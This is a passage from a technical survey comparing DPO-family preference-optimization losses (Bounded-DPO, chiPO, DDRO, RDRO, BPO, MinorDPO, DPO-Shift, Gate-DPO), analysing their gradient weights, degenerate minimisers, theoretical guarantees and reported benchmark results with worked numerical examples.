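A policy that always answers prompt x with y_w behaves very differently from any ordinary language model. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is −log π_ref(y_w | x), which is 0.92 nats in the running example and 71 nats for the 200-token response.

The ideal policy of the RLHF objective moves much less. If the 200-token response has a reward of 1.10, all other responses have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1, the ideal policy raises the response's log-likelihood by 11 nats, from −71 to −60, and still almost never generates it. β determines how far the ideal RLHF policy moves from the reference policy, whereas the minimiser of Bounded-DPO with one pair is the same for every β.

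The loss also does little to slow training. At β = 0.1, the chosen log-likelihood must rise by about 10 nats before the chosen weight falls to half its starting value, even if the rejected response's probability is already near zero. Staying near the reference policy therefore depends on a low learning rate and early stopping.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum can be far from the reference policy, but argue that real language models stay close to it, even with a high learning rate and many epochs. They report a KL divergence of 177 for Bounded-DPO, 240 for DPO-Positive and 372 for DPO after 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Even 177 is a large divergence. In their main experiments, they trained for at most three epochs, with learning rates 50 to 100 times lower, and evaluated each method at its best combination of learning rate and number of epochs.

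### The degenerate minimisers of DPO

A worse problem with DPO is that many of its minimisers are useless policies. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes all the minimisers for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter. Each pair's margin can then change independently of the others, and the total loss approaches its minimum of zero only if every margin goes to infinity.

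A policy reaches this minimum if it gives no probability to any rejected response and some probability, however little, to every chosen one. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to texts that appear nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues point out that β affects only how quickly training reaches the minimum. They consider the setting fairly realistic, since most datasets contain only one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

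Bounded-DPO removes these degenerate minimisers when each prompt has one pair, because its loss keeps falling until the chosen response has all the probability.

Giving every response its own parameter leaves out the interference between similar responses, so Fisch and colleagues also study a bag-of-words model, in which a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. In an invented example, the model has a vocabulary of four equally likely words and generates three-word responses. The chosen response is "the plan works" and the rejected one is "the plan fails".

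The words "the" and "plan" occur in both responses, so their contributions to the DPO gradient cancel. Training raises the score of "works" and lowers that of "fails". The probability of the chosen response rises from 1.6% to 2.2%, then falls as "works" takes probability from the other words. By the time the score of "works" has risen by 3, the chosen response has a probability of 0.2%, and the model writes "works works works" 75% of the time.

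Fisch and colleagues prove that, in this model, DPO steadily lowers an upper limit on the chosen response's probability and shifts probability towards responses that repeat the word with the largest difference in counts. The chosen response's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping training early enough to protect the chosen responses in similar pairs therefore means learning too little from pairs that differ more.

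The Bounded-DPO floor also holds in the bag-of-words model, because the proof uses only the loss. At λ = 0.5, the chosen response's probability cannot fall below 0.8% unless the loss rises above its starting value. But no setting of the word scores gives "the plan works" a probability above 1/27, or 3.7%. The theorem that the minimiser gives the chosen response a probability of 1 applies only to models that can assign that probability.

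The degenerate minimisers arise partly because an ordinary dataset leaves out almost all pairs of possible responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO has a unique optimum when its objective covers all these pairs and weights both orderings of each pair by how often judges prefer them.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the preference labels and a regulariser that does not. In ordinary DPO, the regulariser covers only the labelled responses, so it does not determine the level of their probabilities. They repair the loss by extending the regulariser to all possible responses. If an optimum then exists, every unseen or tied response has the same probability ratio C at that optimum. Responses that win more than they lose have a ratio above C, and those that lose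 more have a ratio below it.

With a single pair, this implies that the chosen response becomes more likely than under the reference policy. The average of all ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, is always 1, and the chosen response has the highest ratio, so its ratio must exceed 1. Bounded-DPO's floor lets the chosen response's probability fall by up to half, but it applies throughout training, whereas this result describes only the optimum. Covering every possible response is impossible in practice, so Guo and colleagues treat all unseen responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

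### What Bounded-DPO gives up

In DPO, σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability that y_w beats y_l and σ(−m) the probability that y_l beats y_w, so the two always add up to 1. Bounded-DPO treats the chosen and rejected responses differently, so swapping them does more than reverse the sign of the margin. For β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5:

| Policy | σ(margin) with y_w as chosen | σ(margin) with y_l as chosen | Sum |
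|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Policy A | 0.483 | 0.344 | 0.827 |
| Policy B | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.997 |
| Both responses ten times as likely | 0.515 | 0.515 | 1.030 |

These numbers cannot be the probabilities of the two possible labels. A shortfall from 1 cannot represent ties either, because the sum sometimes exceeds 1. Minimising the loss therefore no longer estimates rewards from the labels, and the derivation that leads from DPO to the ideal RLHF policy no longer applies. Cho and colleagues do not replace it with another justification, such as the consistency proofs that exist for some density-ratio losses.

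The difference matters most when judges disagree. Suppose half of them prefer one response and half prefer the other, so the data contains the pair equally often in both orders. In DPO, the upward and downward pushes on each response cancel, and the policy doesn't change. Bounded-DPO pushes each response up with a weight of 0.05 when it is chosen, but down with a weight of only 0.025 when it is rejected, so both become more likely. The loss keeps falling until the two share all the probability, even if both are mediocre.

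More generally, a response that wins a share q of its comparisons with another response starts with a net push proportional to

q − λ(1 − q)

which is positive when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). In DPO, where λ is effectively 1, a response has to win more than half of its comparisons to get an upward push. At λ = 0.5, winning more than a third is enough. A response that loses 60% of its comparisons would thus initially become more likely, leaving aside the effects of other responses.

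Most datasets have only one label per pair, so exact reversals are rare. But noisy labels on similar pairs could have a comparable effect, because the same model parameters are trained on all of them. The bias would appear directly in a version of Bounded-DPO that counted both orders of each pair, as Mistral AI's loss does.

### χPO: a guarantee on reward instead of likelihood

A guarantee could instead concern how good the policy's answers are. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove one for χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), which replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm:

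L_χPO = −log σ(β[(ρ_w + log ρ_w) − (ρ_l + log ρ_l)])

The full method also clips the margin to a range set by the largest possible reward. The extra terms come from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. For a response whose ratio is well above 1, the χ² penalty is much stronger than the KL penalty, so it discourages assigning high probability to responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

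The change does little to stop both responses from becoming less likely. The weight ratio is

k = (1 + ρ_l)/(1 + ρ_w)

which is 1 at the start and returns to 1 if both ratios approach zero. With β = 0.1, policy A has a χPO loss of 0.446 and policy B a loss of 0.559. χPO therefore ranks policy A first, as DPO does.

What Huang and colleagues prove is that, with a suitable β and N pairs, the trained policy's average reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times

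V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ)/N)

Here R is the largest possible reward, V bounds the difference between the scaled values β(ρ + log ρ) of two responses, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient C is the average of the comparison policy's probability ratios over its own responses. It is small when the reference policy often produces the same responses.

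In the running example, a policy that always gives the chosen response has C = 1/0.4 = 2.5. For a policy that always writes the same 200-token text, C is about 10³¹ and the bound is useless. χPO's guarantee is therefore informative about policies that spread their probability over many plausible responses. Bounded-DPO's guarantee applies to one exact text and doesn't cover the quality of anything else the policy writes.

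The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that the model can represent the ideal policy for the new penalty, and that training finds the exact optimum. The factor e^(2R) is about as large as the one in the DPO+NLL guarantee. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know in advance.

Huang and colleagues also show that DPO+NLL does not have the same guarantee in general. The earlier proof for DPO+NLL swaps a maximum and a minimum, a step that requires the class of reward functions to be convex. Neural networks do not meet this condition.

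In one constructed example, χPO does protect a response that DPO suppresses. The reference policy gives a decent response a probability of 0.5 and two rare responses 1/(2N) each. One of the rare responses is excellent and the other is bad, but with some probability neither appears in the N pairs, so the labels cannot show which is which. Suppose that training guesses wrong. With N = 10 and β = 0.1, the formulas for the two optimal policies give:

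| Response | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data and puts almost all of the probability on a response that is not in the data. χPO makes the decent response more likely than before. This increase holds in this example but does not follow from the general theorem.

Huang and colleagues also ran a preliminary comparison of χPO and DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. With β = 0.05 and one epoch, which they describe as standard settings for DPO, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With β = 0.005 and four epochs, χPO had a win rate of 51.6% and DPO 0.5%.

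## Bounded density ratios for preferred and non-preferred responses

Bounded-DPO mixes two models' probabilities of a single rejected response. Another group of losses uses a mixture of the distributions of preferred and non-preferred responses. These losses do not need matched pairs and can learn from single responses labelled good or bad, such as chat replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Density ratios and where they diverge

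The distribution of responses that annotators label as preferred is p⁺(y | x), and the distribution of those they label as non-preferred is p⁻(y | x). A density ratio divides the probability of a response under one distribution by its probability under another. The ratio p⁺/p⁻ is above 1 for responses more typical of the preferred data.

A response in the middle of a ranked list counts as preferred against worse responses and as non-preferred against better ones. According to *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), the density ratio p⁺/p⁻ still reflects the true ranking if the ratio of preferred to non-preferred weight is at least as high for a better rank as for a worse one.

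Density ratios are hard to estimate where the denominator is small. If a response has a probability of 0.1 under p⁺ and 0.0001 under p⁻, the ratio is 1,000, and if p⁻ never produces it, the ratio is infinite. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, show that the largest value of the ratio governs how fast an estimate converges as samples accumulate. Their remedy is to put a mixture in the denominator:

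p/(tp + (1 − t)p′), with t between 0 and 1

The denominator is at least tp, so this relative density ratio cannot exceed 1/t. With t = 0.5, the ratio of 1,000 becomes 1.998. A larger t makes the ratio smoother and easier to estimate, but also brings it closer to 1 everywhere, so it distinguishes less between the distributions.

### Direct Density Ratio Optimization

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, apply density ratios to preference training. In their setting, the reference policy writes the responses and annotators label each one. If a share t of the responses is preferred, then

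π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻

Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) aims to learn a policy equal to p⁺, the distribution of preferred responses. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding every response that annotators reject would give the same distribution. DDRO assumes that t, the share of the reference policy's responses that are preferred, is the same for every prompt, although hard questions presumably produce fewer good answers than easy ones.

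Solving the assumption for p⁻/p⁺ and putting the policy where p⁺ stands gives the model's estimate of the ratio:

g = (1/ρ − t)/(1 − t)

where ρ = π_θ/π_ref, as before. The loss treats g as the odds that a response is non-preferred, and penalises wrong predictions as logistic regression does:

L_DDRO = (average of log(1 + g) over preferred responses) + (average of log(1 + 1/g) over non-preferred responses)

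For t = 0.5, a preferred response contributes log 2 − log ρ_w to the loss, and a non-preferred one contributes log 2 − log(2 − ρ_l). The second term becomes infinite when ρ_l reaches 2, because the estimate of p⁻ for that response falls to zero even though the response is in the non-preferred data. Beyond 2, the estimate is negative and the loss is undefined. A language model can easily reach this point, because the log-likelihood of a non-preferred response has to rise by only 0.69 nats, and training on similar preferred responses can cause that through the shared parameters.

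Higuchi and Suzuki saw gradient spikes during training and removed them by applying log σ to each response's loss. For t = 0.5, differentiating the smoothed loss gives a chosen weight of ρ_w/(2 + ρ_w) and a rejected weight of ρ_l/(4 − ρ_l). The rejected weight now reaches only 1 at ρ_l = 2. However, the chosen weight shrinks towards zero as the chosen response becomes less likely, which is when it most needs support. The full loss also includes a KL penalty, but the developers left it out of the gradient for stability, so it has no effect on training.

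### What statistical consistency means here

A method is statistically consistent if the policy it learns converges to the true target as the number of samples grows. Higuchi and Suzuki argue that DPO lacks this property when preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry. For example, suppose judges prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each two times out of three. Under Bradley–Terry, equal preferences require equal reward differences, and the differences around this cycle sum to zero. Each difference must therefore be zero, which gives a predicted preference of one half instead of two thirds.

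DDRO makes no assumption about how judges compare responses, but it would not learn this cycle either. Each of the three responses wins half of its comparisons overall, so once developers split the pairs into individually labeled responses, p⁺ and p⁻ are identical, and DDRO also treats the responses as equally good. It is consistent for p⁺, which does not record which response beats which.

The convergence theorem requires the mixture assumption, a policy that exactly minimises the unsmoothed loss without the KL penalty, and density ratios that stay within a bounded interval. It does not cover the smoothed loss that developers use in practice. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller dataset, but it contains a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest nonzero probability that p⁺ assigns to any response. If p⁺ assigns a probability of 10⁻³¹ to a 200-token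 response, this factor is at least 10⁶².

### Relative Density Ratio Optimization

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, keep the mixture assumption but estimate a different ratio:

p⁺/π_ref = p⁺/(t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻)

This is a relative density ratio, so it lies between 0 and 1/t. The policy's estimate of it is simply ρ. Their method, RDRO, trains the policy to tell preferred responses from responses of the reference policy. It needs no samples from the reference policy, because the mixture assumption lets the two labelled datasets stand in for them. The loss for each kind of response is

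preferred: (1 + t) log(1 + ρ_w) − log ρ_w

non-preferred: (1 − t) log(1 + ρ_l)

and the corresponding weights are

d_w = (1 − tρ_w)/(1 + ρ_w)

d_l = (1 − t)ρ_l/(1 + ρ_l)

The weight on the preferred response reaches zero at ρ_w = 1/t and is negative above it, so training makes the response less likely once the ratio passes that point. The weight on the rejected response goes to zero as the response becomes less likely and never exceeds 1 − t. RDRO limits each response's weight before the gradients are combined, whereas gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shrinks the combined gradient of a batch after one extreme response may already have set its direction.

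For t = 0.5, these are the losses of the policies in the running example, adding the terms for the two responses:

| | DDRO | Smoothed DDRO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.386 | −0.811 | 1.386 |
| Policy A | 2.080 | −0.811 | 1.722 |
| Policy B | 0.288 | −1.253 | 1.158 |

All three losses favour policy B, which made the chosen response more likely. But smoothed DDRO gives policy A nearly the same loss as the reference policy, even though A cut the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 0.1.

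Minimising the RDRO loss recovers p⁺ exactly if the data are unlimited, the model is flexible enough and the mixture assumption is correct. For finite data, Takahashi and colleagues bound the average squared difference between π_θ and p⁺ over preferred responses. Like the DDRO bound, this bound shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, but it has a factor of 1/t in place of the very large 1/m². They conclude that RDRO has a much tighter guarantee than DDRO.

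There are reasons to doubt that the bound is informative for language models:

- The theorem needs limits on the slope and curvature of the functions that define the loss. For the logistic version used in training, these limits exist only if the policy's ratios stay between two positive numbers, whereas training drives ρ_l towards zero.
- The proof measures the loss's sensitivity to the ratio π_θ/π_ref, but the complexity of the model in terms of π_θ alone. Converting one into the other brings in a factor of 1/π_ref(y | x), which the bound omits. It is about 10³¹ for the 200-token response.
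- Squared differences between tiny probabilities are tiny. If no response has a probability above 10⁻³¹ under p⁺, a policy that never produces any of them has an error of at most 10⁻⁶².

### How this differs from Bounded-DPO

Both methods use a mixture, but they mix different things:

| | Bounded-DPO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|
| What is mixed | the policy and the reference policy | p⁺ and p⁻ |
| Role of the mixture | computed for y_l at every step | assumed to equal the reference policy |
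| Limit from the mixture | a floor under the rejected term | a ceiling of 1/t on p⁺/π_ref |
| Optimum | all probability on y_w, for a single pair | p⁺, if the assumptions hold |

RDRO also limits the loss reduction from suppressing a non-preferred response to (1 − t) log 2. This limit comes from the logistic loss, not from the ceiling on the ratio. For a single pair at t = 0.5, it implies that the chosen response keeps at least 43% of its reference probability as long as the loss does not exceed its starting value. The corresponding figure for Bounded-DPO at λ = 0.5 is 50%.

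The ceiling keeps p⁺ close to the reference policy. At t = 0.5, p⁺ makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference policy does, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most 0.69 nats. For a 200-token response, the ceiling allows an average log-probability gain of about 0.003 nats per token. RDRO can make a model more likely to give the good answers it already produces, but it can hardly teach the model answers it almost never writes.

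Recovering p⁺ also requires the reference policy to be the assumed mixture of p⁺ and p⁻. If it is not, the loss still favours a ratio of p⁺/(t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻), but multiplying that ratio by π_ref no longer gives p⁺. This is usually the case with public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models.

### How the rejected weight fades

Chen and colleagues tabulate the weights for DDRO without smoothing, at t = 0.5, and for three losses from direct imitation learning (DIL), another approach based on density ratios. One of these, DIL-BCE, is RDRO with t = 0. The rejected weights depend only on ρ_l:

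| ρ_l | DDRO: ρ_l/(2 − ρ_l) | DIL-BCE: ρ_l/(1 + ρ_l) | DIL-UKL: ρ_l | DIL-LSIF: ρ_l² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

All four weights shrink quickly once the rejected response becomes less likely. The DIL-BCE column equals the weight ratio k in Bounded-DPO at λ = 0.5, even though the two losses are derived differently. The first row shows DDRO's instability, as its weight jumps to 19 just before ρ_l reaches 2.

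The weights on chosen responses differ more. The weight is always 1 in DDRO and DIL-UKL. In DIL-BCE it is 1/(1 + ρ_w), which shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely. In DIL-LSIF it is ρ_w, so training pushes hardest on chosen responses that have already become more likely.

Training can still go badly when the weight on rejected responses fades. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DDRO, the model scored zero on two mathematics benchmarks and averaged 16.5 over six benchmarks, compared with 24.3 for DPO and 36.4 for DIL-BCE. Using their reward calibration to rebalance the gradients from preferred and rejected responses raised DDRO's average to 36.3. DDRO did not have this problem with Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 45.3, slightly above DPO's 44.8.

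### Experiments with RDRO

Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with DDRO and with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), an earlier method for unpaired labels. They trained four instruction-tuned models for one epoch on each of two datasets, repeating every run with three random seeds. UF-G, a subset of UltraFeedback, has 6,088 preferred and 9,644 non-preferred responses, one per prompt. MIX-14K has 6,750 of each kind and comes from a paired dataset, so they could also train DPO on the original pairs. They set t to the share of preferred responses in the data, which was 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K.

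The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, in percent, after a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers:

| Data | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
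| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| MIX-14K | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO had the highest averages on UF-G, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, it performed about as well as DDRO. DPO did clearly better on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models, so the results do not show a general advantage for either kind of loss. All methods used the same learning rate, a tenth of the rate Higuchi and Suzuki used for KTO, so KTO may not have performed as well as it could.

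On UF-G, RDRO beat DDRO at every value of t that Takahashi and colleagues tried. This is reassuring for developers who cannot measure t, but it also suggests that the gains do not depend on recovering p⁺, which would require the correct t.

When Llama 8B was trained on UF-G, smoothed DDRO had smaller gradients than RDRO but moved the log-ratios of both preferred and non-preferred responses much further from zero. RDRO still widened the gap between them. Its smaller shifts are consistent with the weights, since at t = 0.39 RDRO stops pushing a preferred response up once it has gained 0.94 nats.

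### Bregman preference optimization

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, use ratio estimation for paired data. Their method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), matches two ratios for each pair. One is the probability that judges prefer y_l divided by the probability that they prefer y_w. The other is the model's version of it:

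R = (ρ_l/ρ_w)^β

BPO measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Each convex function gives a different loss, one of which is the DPO loss. If the model is flexible enough, all of these losses have the same optimal policy as DPO.

BPO's loss depends only on ρ_l/ρ_w, so the chosen and rejected weights are always equal and k stays at 1, as in DPO. BPO changes only how much each pair counts, although Chen and colleagues group it with the losses that treat the two responses separately.

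SBA, the version that performed best in Kim and colleagues' tests, can increase its weights as the margin grows, while DPO's decrease. With β = 0.1 and SBA's power parameter set to 0.5, both weights start at 0.05, as in DPO. At a margin of 2.20, they have risen to 0.076, while DPO's have fallen to 0.010. Even so, when Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, SBA's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 57.0%, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and its responses were more varied.

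## Cutoffs, fixed factors and gates on the rejected gradient

Developers can also keep the DPO loss almost unchanged and reduce the rejected response's weight directly. MinorDPO cuts this weight to zero once the rejected response is less likely than under the reference policy. DPO-Shift multiplies the weight by the same factor for every pair, while Gate-DPO uses a factor that depends on the rejected response's current token probabilities. Reward calibration rescales the chosen and rejected weights according to the lengths of the two gradients.

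MinorDPO, DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO all fit one formula:

L = −log σ(β[log ρ_w − F log ρ_l])

F is a factor between 0 and 1, and training treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. The weights are therefore

d_w = βσ(−m) and d_l = F · βσ(−m)

so the weight ratio k is simply F. The three methods differ in how they choose it.

Before the first token where the two responses differ, the upward and downward pushes act on the same tokens in the same context, so in DPO they cancel. As a side effect, a factor F below 1 leaves an upward push of (1 − F)d_w, which works like weak SFT on the shared opening.

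### MinorDPO: a cutoff at the reference probability

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, published the simplest of these losses about ten months before Bounded-DPO. It keeps the rejected log-ratio only when it is positive:

L_MinorDPO = −log σ(β[log ρ_w − max(0, log ρ_l)])

The weight ratio is 1 when ρ_l is above 1 and 0 when ρ_l is below 1. The slope is undefined at exactly 1, where every pair starts, so the first training step depends on how the developer writes the code. PyTorch's `relu` function uses a slope of 0 at that point, while its `clamp` function uses a slope of 1.

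Xie and colleagues argue that β limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy in the RLHF objective, but in DPO only controls how quickly the gradient weights shrink as the margin grows. Both log-ratios can therefore keep falling in DPO as long as the gap between them widens. They also note that a rejected response is often just less good than the chosen one, rather than wrong. MinorDPO therefore stops pushing down a rejected response's probability once it falls to the reference policy's level, and it adds no new hyperparameter.

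The MinorDPO paper describes its result as closer to the original RLHF objective, which is only partly true. MinorDPO does limit the push on each response separately, but the ideal RLHF policy can make a rejected response far less likely than the reference policy does. In the running example, if judges prefer y_w three times out of four and β = 0.1, the ideal policy makes y_l at least 23,000 times less likely. The KL penalty barely opposes this because it averages over the policy's own responses, which then almost never include y_l.

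The cutoff protects the chosen response well. If the loss for a single pair is no higher than at the start, the margin is at least 0, so

log ρ_w ≥ max(0, log ρ_l) ≥ 0

The chosen response is then at least as likely as under the reference policy, whereas Bounded-DPO at λ = 0.5 guarantees only half of that probability. Xie and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from the same argument as the Bounded-DPO bound and has the same limitations. In the running example, policy A's loss is 0.765 and policy B's is 0.659, so MinorDPO ranks them in the intended order.

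The drawback is that MinorDPO may not suppress the rejected response at all. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the disentanglement band runs from k = 0.3 to 0.83. When the rejected response is below its reference probability, k is 0, and raising the chosen response's probability also raises the rejected one's through the shared parameters. When the rejected response is above its reference probability, k is 1, and training lowers it again. With small steps, the rejected response hovers around its reference probability. k is 1 about 30% of the time, so its average is 0.3, the lower edge of the band. The chosen response keeps gaining probability, at a rate of 0.64 on the scale where DPO's rate was −0.20.

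As with Bounded-DPO's early stopping, this is a problem mainly when the rejected response is wrong or unsafe. If the reference policy gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, the loss leaves that probability at 10% unless the chosen response's probability rises enough to displace it. Xie and colleagues warn that MinorDPO may under-fit some data and suggest a higher learning rate. This speeds up learning from the chosen response, but it cannot push down a rejected response whose gradient has a weight of zero.

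### DPO-Shift: one factor for every pair

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected log-ratio by a number f, normally between 0 and 1:

L_DPO-Shift = −log σ(β[log ρ_w − f log ρ_l])

The limit always applies, with a weight ratio of f for every pair. Yang and colleagues tested fixed values from 0.5 to 0.99. They also tested schedules that change f linearly during training, either raising it from a minimum of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 to 1 or lowering it from 1 to that minimum. When f is 1, the method is the same as DPO. If squeezing is worst once rejected responses are already unlikely, a falling schedule makes more sense because it weakens the rejected gradient late in training.

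The motivation is that chosen and rejected responses are often nearly the same. In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses consist of the single word "Female." DPO gets no training signal from such a pair because the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel. Scaling the downward push by f = 0.9 leaves a tenth of the upward push.

The main theoretical result compares one training step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same policy. It tracks the chosen log-likelihood and the share of pairs with ρ_w above ρ_l, smoothed with a sigmoid so that it has a slope. With s_w and s_l again standing for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, the differences between DPO-Shift and DPO after the step are

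chosen log-likelihood: (1 − f) · average of a_1⟨s_w, s_l⟩

share ranked correctly: (1 − f) · average of a_2(⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²)

where a_1 and a_2 are positive scale factors. The reason is simple. Compared with DPO, the DPO-Shift step leaves out a fraction 1 − f of the push against the rejected response, which is the same as adding a small step along s_l. That step raises the chosen log-likelihood if the two gradients point in similar directions. It usually raises the rejected log-likelihood by more, which narrows the gap.

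In the entanglement example, ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is 1.2 and ‖s_l‖² is 4. Lowering f from 1 to 0.5 raises the chosen response's rate by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, from −0.20 to +0.40. It also slows the gap's growth by 0.5 × (4 − 1.2) = 1.4, from 2.60 to 1.20.

Yang and colleagues conclude that f should be close to 1, so that the chosen response gains log-probability while the margin shrinks only slightly. The theorem does not support this choice. Both effects are proportional to 1 − f, so a value near 1 makes both small without changing their ratio. The gradients determine that ratio. In the example, the margin shrinks by 2.3 nats for each nat the chosen response gains.

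They also measured the two products for an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, and ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖² was negative for 81.7%. The averages they report imply a typical exchange rate of about 4.4 nats of gap per nat of chosen log-likelihood.

The percentages also show how much a single factor ignores. The second expression can be positive only if the first is, so the pairs fall into three groups:

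| Share of pairs | Effect of f < 1 on the chosen response | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | better than DPO | worse |
| 18% | better | better |
| 29% | worse | worse |

The trade-off in the theorem therefore applies to only about half of the pairs. For more than a quarter, whose gradients point in opposing directions, a factor below 1 improves neither measure. Yang and colleagues suggest computing the inner product for each training pair beforehand and choosing f below 1 where it is positive and above 1 where it is negative, but leave this to future work.

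Applying a factor above 1 to all pairs is dangerous. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. This is unsurprising given the loss. If both log-likelihoods fall by 100 nats, the difference log ρ_w − 1.05 log ρ_l grows by 5, so the loss improves even though both responses have become less likely. The net gradient also lowers the likelihood of text that the two responses share.

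The theorem also considers each pair separately, so it leaves out how training on one pair affects another. It uses the same sigmoid weight for both methods, although the two losses give the same weight only when ρ_l = 1. Once the rejected response has become less likely, DPO-Shift has the smaller margin and therefore the larger chosen weight.

With f below 1, the loss rises if both responses become less likely by the same factor, whereas the DPO loss would not change. But the rejected response's contribution still has no limit. A fall of 1/f nats in the rejected log-likelihood offsets a fall of one nat in the chosen one, so at f = 0.5 the rejected one must fall by two nats. Policy A, which nearly eliminated the rejected response and made the chosen one four times less likely, still has a lower loss than policy B at f = 0.5 (0.595 versus 0.643). Policy B has the lower loss only when f is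 below about one third, which is lower than any value Yang and colleagues tried.

A constant factor also cannot adapt to the state of a pair. Mouiche and Bahi object that DPO-Shift treats a rejected response that is still likely the same way as one the policy has almost stopped producing. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for vision-language models, instead uses a factor that varies between 0 and 1 and shrinks once the pair's reward gap exceeds a target proportional to the combined length of the two responses.

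### Gate-DPO: a factor based on current token probabilities

Gate-DPO computes a separate factor for each rejected response at every training step. It starts from the probabilities p_1, …, p_T that the current policy gives to the response's T tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Mouiche and Bahi summarise them in one of two ways:

sequence-level: s = exp((1/T) Σ log p_t)

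token-level: s = the 10% quantile of p_1, …, p_T

The sequence-level statistic is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The token-level one is the value below which the least likely tenth of the tokens fall. The gate is then

G = σ(50 · (s − threshold))

with a threshold of 0.10 for the geometric mean and 0.005 for the quantile. The number 50 sets how steeply the gate changes near the threshold. The loss is

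L_Gate-DPO = −log σ(β[log ρ_w − G log ρ_l])

and k = G. The gate is one half at the threshold, close to 1 well above it and smaller below it.

The two statistics can give very different gates. Suppose a rejected response has 20 tokens, 17 with a probability of 0.9 and three with a probability of 0.001. The geometric mean is 0.32, so the sequence-level gate is almost exactly 1. The 10% quantile is 0.001, so the token-level gate is 0.45. The token-level gate can therefore detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise fluent response. But it is a single number for the whole response, so it also weakens the gradient on the 17 likely tokens.

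Since s cannot be negative, neither gate can close completely:

sequence-level floor: σ(−50 × 0.10) = σ(−5) ≈ 0.7%

token-level floor: σ(−50 × 0.005) = σ(−0.25) ≈ 44%

The token-level gate therefore never removes more than 56% of the rejected weight, because its threshold is so close to zero that the input can fall only slightly below it. With a steepness of 10 instead of 50, the sequence-level floor would be 27%.

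This difference determines whether suppression ever stops. In the entanglement example, the rejected response's probability stops falling when k reaches 0.3. The sequence-level gate reaches 0.3 when the geometric mean is 0.083, so suppression stops at that point. The token-level gate stays above 0.3, so the probability continues to fall as long as the gradients' lengths and directions don't change.

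#### Why the gate is left out of the gradient

The gate G depends on the policy, so automatic differentiation would normally differentiate through it. Mouiche and Bahi instead treat G as a constant, which keeps the rejected gradient pointing in the right direction.

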